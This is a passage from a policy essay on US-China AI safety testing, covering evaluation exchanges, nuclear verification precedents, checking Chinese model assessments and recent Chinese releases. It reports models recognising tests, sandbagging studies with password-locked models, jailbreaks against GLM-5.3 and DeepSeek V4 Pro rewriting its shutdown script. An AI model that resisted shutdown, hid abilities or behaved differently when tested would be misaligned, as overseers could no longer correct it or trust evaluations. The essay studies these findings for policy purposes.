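Each input changes the result in proportion, so the one people disagree about most decides the answer. Better adoption could at most double the benefit in the starting case, but the value of a month of lead has no such limit. That value includes profits, military advantage and time for American developers to test carefully, and some people think the lead could decide who dominates the century. Bessent's remarks about the race imply an enormous value. Someone who values a month of lead that highly should refuse Sheehan's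 technique unless the disaster is both likely and vast.

Even Bessent's view leaves room for an exchange. Sharing risk categories, thresholds and general testing practice gives up roughly none of the lead, so it is worthwhile however much a month of lead is worth, as long as it does a little good. His offer to exchange "best practices" is therefore consistent with his insistence on the lead. People who value a month of lead much less, perhaps because they expect the lead to shrink anyway, can justify going as far as sharing Sheehan's technique.

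RAND considers the possibility that skilled Chinese researchers will soon discover most American techniques for themselves. This is a common argument for sharing, because it would make a leak less harmful. But it would also make sharing less useful, so the argument is weaker than it seems. If Chinese testers would have found a technique next month, sharing it now brings only one month of extra safety.

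RAND also warns that making AI safer may encourage riskier use, just as better seatbelts and brakes may encourage people to drive faster. If safer models led Chinese organisations, including the armed forces, to use AI in a third more settings where it is risky, the whole benefit would vanish, because 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. This is most likely with techniques that make a model more reliable, and less likely with tests of whether a model would help with biological weapons, because passing such a test does not make a model more useful to an army.

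### Nuclear locks and laboratory visits

American officials have faced similar choices over nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a warhead without authority. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet detonation could have started a war. Sharing the designs lost the Americans almost none of their lead because, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

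American policymakers decided differently about Pakistan. RAND reports that they feared better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall risk. The parts of an AI assessment most like the early locks are those a tester can explain as an idea, such as keeping the tasks private or checking whether a model can detect that it is being tested. Elicitation recipes are not much like them, because a recipe is itself a way to get more capability out of a model.

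The exchange between the American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories is a closer precedent for dealing with Beijing. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, by Prindle (1998), who managed the China programmes at Sandia National Laboratories, traces it to July 1994, when Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Department of Energy to establish scientific contacts. Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, led the exchange, which aimed to help keep Chinese weapons secure. The Americans offered methods for tracking nuclear material and monitoring arms control agreements, which did not require them to explain how to improve a weapon.

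According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. What they learned about the depth and geology of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. A Chinese official who knows this history might expect American AI testers to have a second purpose too, as Jeannette Chu's remarks about exploiting vulnerabilities suggest.

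The exchange ended in a spying scandal. On 25 May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other American warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The FBI investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors indicted Lee on 59 counts related to mishandling nuclear weapons information but never charged him with espionage, and the case later collapsed. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that Beijing denied all spying and argued that open sources offered ample information on American weapons.

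The committee also suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists had met without proper controls. Marco Di Capua rejected this in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, arguing that elaborate controls had existed from the start and that suspending the programme set back arms control. In a Stanford assessment, *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky criticised the theft allegations. These rebuttals do not prove that nothing leaked. But the alleged thefts helped China's weapons programme in the 1980s as well as the 1990s, so an exchange that began in 1994 cannot explain all of them.

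*U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (Nextgov, 2014) reports that restarting the laboratory exchanges was still a sensitive subject fifteen years after the Cox report. The break-even calculation leaves out this kind of harm. An exchange that gives away nothing can still end after an unrelated theft is discovered, and future exchanges may become impossible for years. American testers could protect themselves a little by keeping a full record of what they told their Chinese counterparts, which they could use to answer accusations. But they could not stop Congress from treating the distillation campaigns and the safety talks as a single issue. Since the same officials run the incident channel, a scandal over testing could close that channel too.

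## Can Chinese assessments be checked?

Western governments have to judge the information they receive in an exchange as well as what they give away. Suppose a Chinese official tells CAISI that a new Chinese model reached only step 8 of the simulated network attack. If this is true, American defenders can turn to other problems, but if it is false and they believe it, they lose time they needed to prepare. Verification means checking such a claim without relying on the official's word.

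### Four claims in one score

The official is claiming that somebody ran the test, ran it well, reported the score they got, and tested the model people now use.

A laboratory can report its test results accurately and still mislead. It might give a model only ten minutes and no software tools, then report that it failed. Or it might test a model in March, train it further and release it in May. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, its newest model, K3.1 Pro, is Kimi K3 with far more reinforcement learning, which brought gains in every domain. An accurate score for K3 would therefore be a poor guide to K3.1 Pro.

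Good records can settle whether a test took place, what the score was and which model produced it. How well the testers did their job is a matter of degree, so another expert has to judge it by looking at the tools, the running time and the number of attempts, and may still disagree.

### What testers learn from published weights

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so Western testers can often ignore the official's statement and test the models themselves. They download the same file a hacker would, which removes most of the doubt about whether they have the right model.

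CAISI (2026) did this in April with DeepSeek V4 Pro, running it on cloud chips against nine sets of tasks. CAISI chose the sets in advance, so it could not pick the tests on which the model did badly. Two of the sets, marked as held out in the table, contain non-public tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on six of the nine sets.

| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
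| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 79 |
| PortBench (held out) | Software engineering | 44 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 71 |

CAISI combined the scores using a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI used the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its scale, a model with 200 more points has three times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

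CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. The choice of tests seems to explain most of the difference, because CAISI got the same result when it repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, GPQA-Diamond. As far as CAISI could tell, DeepSeek had reported accurate scores on tests that suited its model. A Western official who checked only whether a Chinese score was accurate would have missed the effect of the choice of tests.

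The choice of tests also gives Chinese readers a reason to doubt CAISI, which is part of a government that wants to stay ahead of China. A Chinese laboratory could repeat seven of the nine tests but not the two held-out ones, which show some of the largest gaps.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a similar result for another Chinese model. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 42 per cent on PortBench, against 61 for Opus 4.8. Z.ai had published no scores for hacking or safeguards, so CAISI measured both. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working attack code without mentioning a bad purpose.

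Testers have also examined several generations of Moonshot's Kimi models:

- **Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025).** CAISI found that it solved 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5, although it slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test.
- **Kimi K2.5 (2026).** MacCarthy and Schonander cite a risk evaluation which found that it refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did.
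- **Kimi K3 (July 2026).** UK AISI and CAISI gave it a flawed version of the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the repair, and asked it to build the most powerful attack it could. They repeated this for 41 flaws. K3 scored 32 per cent, and Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

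K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. With only 41 attempts, K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the testers could run only a few tests, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from this one set of tasks.

Irregular, a private company, reached a similar result. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was a more reliable attacker than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. On a harder set, K3 made progress but had no verified solutions.

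Moonshot's claim that it trimmed K3.1 Pro's hacking ability is now open to the same kind of check. Nobody outside the company could test the claim when Maier (2026) reviewed the launch in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* on 26 October, but the weights have since appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A tester could run K3 and K3.1 Pro on the same 41 flaws, then retrain K3.1 Pro on attack code, as a determined gang might, and see how much of the skill returns. The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, or about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Governments and security companies can afford that, but most university groups would struggle.

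### What stays hidden

Testers can learn little from published weights about the services Chinese companies offer online. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's online version might give different results, especially on safeguards. The company may put a filter in front of the model, add hidden instructions or serve a compressed copy. Testers can send questions to the online version, but then they depend on the company to treat them like any other customer. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An AI company that recognised a tester's account could similarly tighten its filter for that account.

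Outside researchers can compare the K3 that Moonshot hosts with the official weights run elsewhere. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested both, but Moonshot's version had step-by-step reasoning switched on and a filter in place, while the version on another company's machines had neither. If the two refused different requests, Agarwal could not tell whether the filter or the reasoning caused the difference. A better test would change only one of these at a time.

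Outsiders also cannot run a model on their own machines until its weights are released. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That was a sensible precaution, but meanwhile outsiders had to rely on Z.ai's service and what Z.ai said about the model.

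Models that a laboratory never releases are harder to check. A company may keep its strongest version for its own research, and an army has strong reasons to hide what it uses. Western tests of a downloaded model cannot rule out the existence of a stronger one.

The West's best way of checking therefore depends on a commercial choice by Chinese companies. If Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, perhaps because Beijing wanted to keep hacking tools from spreading, the world might be safer from gangs, but CAISI would know much less about Chinese models.

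### When honest testers get it wrong

Test results can mislead even when everyone is honest. A simulated network is tidier than a real one, and its planted string of characters is an obvious target. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of such tests may recognize these signs and behave more cautiously than with a real user. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes stated in its output that it seemed to be in a test. If a model refuses dangerous requests only when it detects a test, the testers will overrate its safeguards.

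A model can also hide a dangerous ability by underperforming on tests. In 2024 researchers led by Teun van der Weij instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while still performing well on ordinary questions. They also trained models to hide an ability from anyone who did not supply a password. A developer could in principle publish such a model, and foreign testers might find it harmless. In experiments, a little further training often brings the hidden ability back, and anyone with the weights can do that training.

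Ordinary mistakes may be more common than either of these. When CAISI left out a short prompt that Z.ai recommends, GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests fell by 5 to 10 per cent. The language of the test matters too. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, so a tester working only in English would have missed most of the censorship. Other behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, might also vary between languages.

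All this weakens Western assurances to China at least as much as Chinese assurances to the West. The strongest American models are closed. CAISI tests them with some of their safeguards switched off to see their full ability, and Chinese testers cannot do the same. They cannot retrain Claude to check for hidden abilities, or even confirm that the version CAISI tested is the version on sale. If an American official said that a new model had passed its tests, Beijing would have to take all four claims on trust. A Chinese request for a way to check would be reasonable, and it would probably be harder for Washington to grant than Washington's own requests would be for Beijing.

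### Tools for checking closed models

Researchers have proposed several tools for checking claims about a model whose owner will not hand it over. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on such tools one of the safer areas for rivals to share.

The easiest check is a sealed test set. Before the test, the tester writes the tasks and publishes only a digital fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file even slightly. Afterward, a trusted third party can confirm that the file matches the fingerprint. This proves that the tester did not swap in different tasks after seeing the scores. If the tasks stayed secret, the developer also could not have trained on them. The technique is decades old and ready to use, and CAISI could use it to support its statement that it chose its tests for DeepSeek in advance. But a sealed set may stay secret for only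 one test of a closed model, because the developer's servers can record every task the tester sends. An open-weight model can run on the tester's own machines, so the developer does not receive the tasks.

In supervised testing, visitors watch the developer's staff run a test, or run their own test on the developer's computers. They can confirm that the test took place and what the score was, and see whether the staff gave the model proper tools and enough time. The British and American institutes already test unreleased models with the developers' consent, so the procedure is mature, but rivals have never used it on each other's models.

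Joint tests would need rules against spying. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, offers a model. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or insist on supplying the aircraft itself. A Chinese host could likewise inspect the American test software before running it, or run an agreed public program such as Britain's Inspect.

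A verifiable audit is meant to do the same job without visitors. The developer loads the model, and the tester loads the tasks, into a sealed-off part of a chip that neither can look inside. The chip runs the test and issues a signed record with the score and the fingerprints of the model and tasks. The record proves that this model got this score on these tasks. If the developer's online service issues the same kind of record, a customer can confirm that it uses the tested model. The record does not show whether the tasks were good or whether the developer has a stronger model.

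American officials have at least taken an interest in privacy-preserving tests. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying data and models without seeing them, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The larger difficulty is that each side may distrust the other's chips. A Chinese company may suspect an Nvidia chip of leaking information, and an American official may doubt a record signed by a Huawei chip. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market.

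Compute monitoring addresses a different question, whether undeclared models exist. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks, so inspectors who know what the large data centres are doing have a chance of noticing an undeclared run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the International Atomic Energy Agency's framework for nuclear material and describes six layers of checks, some using features built into the chips and others using people. For comparison, it considers systems that depend only on whistleblowers, only on intelligence agencies, or on data centres' records of their work. A company could fool one of these more easily than several at once.

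Compute monitoring is also the least mature of the four tools. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them. Inspections need no new technology, but they require a government to let a rival's officials into its most valuable computing sites, which neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to do. Monitoring would also reveal little about small models or further training of a published model, because both need far fewer chips.

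The kind of exchange Bessent described requires none of these tools, because neither side would be reporting results. They become important if the two governments want to rely on each other's scores for closed models. A supervised test with sealed tasks and a fingerprint of the model would then give officials most of what they need, using existing methods.

### Two hundred tasks each

The quality of the testing is the only claim that records cannot prove, but both sides can compare their methods by testing the same open-weight model. Neither has to share a secret model, and each can check that it has the right file. Suppose CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory each test Kimi K3 on 200 independent tasks drawn at random from the same large collection, and the Chinese testers report a pass rate of 40 per cent while the Americans report 50 per cent.

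Luck in the draw of tasks would produce some difference even if their methods were identical. The standard error of the difference, which is the usual measure of how much luck to expect, is

√(0.4 × 0.6/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200) ≈ 0.0495,

or about five percentage points. The ten-point gap is therefore about two standard errors wide. Identical methods would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty, so the two institutes probably did something differently. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true gap runs from almost zero to nearly 20 points.

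| Chinese and American pass rates | Gap in standard errors, with 200 tasks each | Tasks each side needs for a two-error gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 per cent | 4.1 | 48 |
| 40 and 50 per cent | 2.0 | 196 |
| 40 and 45 per cent | 1.0 | 780 |
| 40 and 42 per cent | 0.4 | about 4,800 |

An exercise of this size would expose a laboratory that gave the model no tools or only a few minutes. It would usually miss smaller differences, such as the effect of Z.ai's short prompt. Even if the true gap were ten points, a single exercise would find a gap of at least two standard errors only about half the time. Realistic tasks take hours to run, so 780 of them would be expensive, and tasks that resemble one another, like the 41 flaws in Chrome's engine, give less information than the same number of unrelated tasks.

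Both sides could get a more precise comparison from the same effort by using the same 200 tasks. Suppose the American setup passes 30 tasks that the Chinese setup fails, and the Chinese setup passes 10 that the American one fails. The gap is still ten points, or 20 tasks, but the standard error falls to √40, or about 6.3 tasks, so the gap is now more than three standard errors wide. The testers could also find out why their results differ on those 40 tasks. The drawback is that both sides see all the tasks, so tasks that testers were about to retire anyway would suit this well.

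Separate exercises on several dangers would also produce false alarms. If two equally good institutes compared scores on ten subjects, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one gap of at least two standard errors. They should agree beforehand to repeat any surprising result before either accuses the other of poor work or bad faith.

A large gap between two scores shows that the methods differ, but not which is better. The higher score usually deserves more trust, because a model rarely passes a well-made task by accident, while a weak setup can easily make it fail. However, a score can be inflated if the scoring program is flawed or the model has seen the answers. NIST's public draft on measuring how much AI helps its users, open for comment until February 2027, might provide a neutral starting point for such arguments, since Chinese testers can read it too.

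### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once ran a similar exercise with nuclear explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which neither country had yet ratified, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic recordings made far away, and the Reagan administration suspected that some had broken the limit. Many seismologists disagreed because they thought the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so a smaller explosion there would produce the same recording.

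In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests on site. Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans lowered an electrical cable into a hole drilled close to the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and instruments recorded how quickly the cable shortened. This gave the speed of the shock wave and so the size of the explosion, which scientists could then compare with the seismic recordings.

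The experiment showed that both countries could let a rival's instruments into a secret site, and it gave seismologists a Soviet explosion of measured size to check their estimates against. Bucknall and colleagues credit it with helping to advance arms control agreements. In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty came into force that December. The experiment was useful even though two explosions could not prove whether every earlier Soviet test had stayed within the limit.

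A joint test of Kimi K3 would help AI testers roughly as the cable helped seismologists, by letting each side see how the other's instruments measure a known object. The comparison is imperfect because an explosion has a definite size, while a model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try. The two governments in 1988 also already had a number to check against, 150 kilotons, and Washington and Beijing have not agreed on an equivalent.

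## Would shared methods change what Chinese developers do?

If CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Kimi K3 together, the Chinese testers might discover that their setup misses some dangerous capabilities. That would protect nobody if Moonshot released its next model regardless of the score. A minimum safety standard works only if developers or regulators change their plans when a model tests badly. Before August 2026, no Chinese developer was publicly known to have done this. Since then, Z.ai has held back one model's weights for two weeks, and Moonshot has reduced the hacking ability of one of its models.

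### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) assessed 18 Chinese and Western models for seven kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

For each risk, the testers used a red line to mark an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line to give early warning that a model needs stronger safeguards. A model that crosses neither is in the green zone. To place a model, the testers considered where it would run, who or what might cause the harm, and whether the model had the skills the harm requires. A model that can copy itself, for instance, is less worrying on a sealed machine than on one with access to a cloud account.

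No model crossed a red line in the July 2025 tests. None crossed the yellow line for hacking or AI research without human control, and only some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or deception. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. It thought a firmer assessment would need more detailed threat models. Western testers with experience of wet-lab studies could help with this.

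Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) came out in February with harder hacking scenarios and tests of possible safeguards. It also looks at agents whose behavior worsens as they add to their own memory and tools. But it covers only five areas and no longer includes biological and chemical weapons, although Kimmel's experts ranked help with such weapons near the top of the subjects for US-Chinese talks.

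The laboratory tests other companies' models once they are available and cannot order changes. Its work shows that Chinese researchers can run a serious assessment, but no company's release depended on the results.

### Who publishes results

Some leading Chinese developers publish safety test results, but they appear to do so for few of their models. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites Concordia AI's finding that five of the ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with at least one release over the past year. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match published results to 31 of them, and only nine of those had results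 by the day of launch.

Both counts can be right, because a company that published results for one of its twenty releases would count as a "yes" for Concordia but as 5 per cent for SemiAnalysis. The lower figure probably makes Chinese practice look worse than it is, because it goes back to 2021 and includes many models too weak to help anyone build a weapon. The higher figure may make it look better than it is, because a "safety result" can be a test for offensive language. Some companies may also run tests that they don't publish.

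Western companies also vary widely in how much safety testing they publish. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found substantial published tests for biological or hacking dangers at only three of seven companies in July 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its table of *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows how much the best of them disclosed, with Anthropic's account of hacking alone covering 58 exercises, three simulated networks and a public set of 39 challenges. But Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag*, found that only one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks it tracks. Most frontier laboratories published capability scores without comparable ones for safety.

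### What Chinese law makes companies test

China's compulsory testing rests on rules that took effect in August 2023. A company must register any generative AI service that could sway public opinion, which includes any general chatbot, before offering it to the public in mainland China. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a testing guide in February 2024. It lists 31 risks under five headings, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination and the infringement of people's rights. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer.

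These questions check what a chatbot says. They don't test whether the model can attack a network from a command line, or whether beginners do better in a laboratory with its help than without it. A model could therefore pass even if it had strong hacking skills or could give useful advice to a weapon maker. The rules also leave out models that a company keeps for its own use, which is where a loss of control might start.

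Other official work on AI is broader but binds companies less. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is a "toolbox" rather than hard law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law puts no new duties on developers (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*). Chen's (2026) *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* describes a state-led benchmark announced in July that deals with data leaks and false answers.

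The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, has tested models regularly since 2024. Its first benchmark tested whether models tend to seek power, but later rounds covered less, as ChinAI's *Abandoned?* noted in 2025. CAICT also does not say which company got which score, so companies do not lose customers over bad results. In a November 2025 report, it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority and found that most coding models lacked safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

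Beijing can write binding rules when it cares about a danger. It has banned companies from offering virtual partners to children, although regulators dropped other requirements that companies would have struggled to meet (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). The export controls Beijing proposed in October come closest to a binding rule on hacking. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports that they would also restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. But the controls are still a draft, and they would regulate exports without requiring a test.

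### Do attention and conduct match?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project gives further reasons to think that Chinese rules and conduct diverge. He points out that DeepSeek reported in its own technical papers that its model gave in to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, up to three times as often as comparable models. Provincial governments have a long record of neglecting safety rules to meet Beijing's other targets, and Beijing now wants AI to spread through 70 per cent of the economy and society within two years. Hello Auto, a shared-bike company, moved into self-driving cars in June 2025. Late that year one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan, although China already had several safety standards for such vehicles.

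Defenders of engagement reply that Chinese attention to extreme risks has grown quickly. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety between April 2023 and May 2024. It later counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models in the second edition of TC260's framework. A third edition followed in September 2026. That month, China's AI regulator warned about loss of control and AI's use in biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

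Xi Jinping spoke of AI "loss of control" in Shanghai in July 2026, his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* cautions that he may not have meant what safety researchers mean by the phrase.

Colville's charge is about conduct, and the evidence above rebuts only the charge that China ignores extreme risks. Most of the research groups behind the papers are at universities, which do not release frontier models, and speeches do not bind companies. Concordia's own monitoring in May 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. The releases since August are better evidence of conduct.

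### Three releases

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that involve building working attacks, the model solved 105 within a two-hour limit, while GLM-5.2 solved 29. In *GLM-5.3*, its own description of the model, Z.ai admits that the model's hacking ability grew "faster than we expected". Z.ai had deliberately trained it to find software flaws, according to Axios, but its skill at exploiting them went further than the company had intended.

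Z.ai postponed releasing the weights and gave selected security partners early access. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company published the weights on 28 August. A Concordia researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

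The partners gained two weeks to find and fix flaws, but the model was still poorly protected when it was released. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests using simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, though anyone with the weights can repeat such tests. Z.ai had added filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to refuse malicious tasks, but none of these is reliable once people run the weights themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, and have set no end date for this requirement, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes.

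Moonshot made a more lasting change to Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking data from its training, and compared it with a similar version trained with the data. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark and the other version scored 90.5 per cent, so removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed. K3.1 Pro still did better than K3, the previous model, so anyone who downloads it gets a better hacking tool than Moonshot offered in July, though a weaker one than the company could have released.

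DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess its V4 Pro model. DeepSeek agreed the fee beforehand and had no say over the tests or findings. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia tested the model through DeepSeek's online interface, with and without guardrails (the filters and other protections around a model). V4 Pro was less capable than the leading open and closed models in all five areas. But when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to its answers, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored only 18 to 47 points.

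In tests of whether the model would let itself be shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. Concordia warns that the model often recognised that it was being tested, so the figures may not predict its behaviour in real use. The report appeared on 26 November, more than three months after the August version it covers. Unless DeepSeek saw the results much earlier, they came too late to affect the release.

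Concordia and Z.ai have also written a procedure for such decisions. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer should set a lower alarm threshold for a model it plans to publish, because publishing is irreversible. They adopt the red and yellow lines of an earlier framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, and add a fourth factor, how well society could withstand the harm. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The DeepSeek results give some reason to reconsider this, since the model interfered with its own shutdown more than three times as often without guardrails, and people often run downloaded weights without them.

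### Method, incentive and state demand

Chinese developers may test little because they don't know how to do it well, because testing isn't profitable, or because the state doesn't ask for it. Sharing methods directly addresses only the first cause, so its value depends on how much of the problem comes from lack of knowledge.

A lack of testing methods explains some of it. The Shanghai testers were least sure about biology, and Z.ai found that training had given its model more hacking skill than planned. Western testers could safely explain how to test a model at intervals during training, so that developers discover unexpected abilities while they can still change the training.

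Z.ai's handling of ExploitGym shows that it already has some skill in testing models. It adjusted the time limits for each model's speed and blocked most of the internet so that the models could not look up answers. Concordia checked whether DeepSeek's model had seen the test questions before and whether it was finding shortcuts. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) presents another suite of frontier-risk tests, built at a Beijing institute. This expertise exists in China, though some companies may have little of it.

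Incentives explain Chinese developers' choices better than a lack of methods does. Z.ai's description of GLM-5.3 gives detailed hacking scores but no results on refusing malicious requests. The scores attract customers who want to secure their software, while a poor refusal rate would only attract criticism. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance and that scarce computing power limits their testing. Scarcity explains shallow testing better than it explains a complete lack of testing, because some tests are inexpensive. AISI estimates that a full run on its simulated network costs $46, so ten runs would cost $460, although retraining a model to bring out hidden skills costs much more.

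Lack of state demand may matter most. Chinese developers write thousands of test questions about forbidden content because they cannot register a chatbot without them. If the internet regulator also required a test of hacking ability for registration, they would find the staff and computing power to run it.

The three causes also compound one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 dangerous models are approaching release. If developers properly test half of them, the tests detect the danger in half of those, and developers hold back 40 per cent of the models that fail, they hold back only 10 of the 100.

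| Change | Dangerous models held back, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Perfect test methods | 20 |
| A law that makes developers test every model and act on the result | 50 |
| Both | 100 |

In this example, perfect methods save 10 models without the testing law and 50 with it. A Western government therefore gains much more from sharing methods with China if Beijing also requires companies to test. As things stand, better methods would mostly help a few willing developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot.

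Supporters of sharing can reply that shared methods could affect regulation, because a regulator cannot require a test that nobody knows how to run. China's content testing moved from guidance to a national standard, which was based on TC260's guide of February 2024 and took effect in November 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's director leads a new standards group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, which also reports calls for mutual recognition of test results. If methods shared with the laboratory reached that group, they could become a legal requirement. That is a reason to share them with people who write standards as well as with companies, but this would work only if Beijing wanted such a rule.

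### Do Western developers meet the floor?

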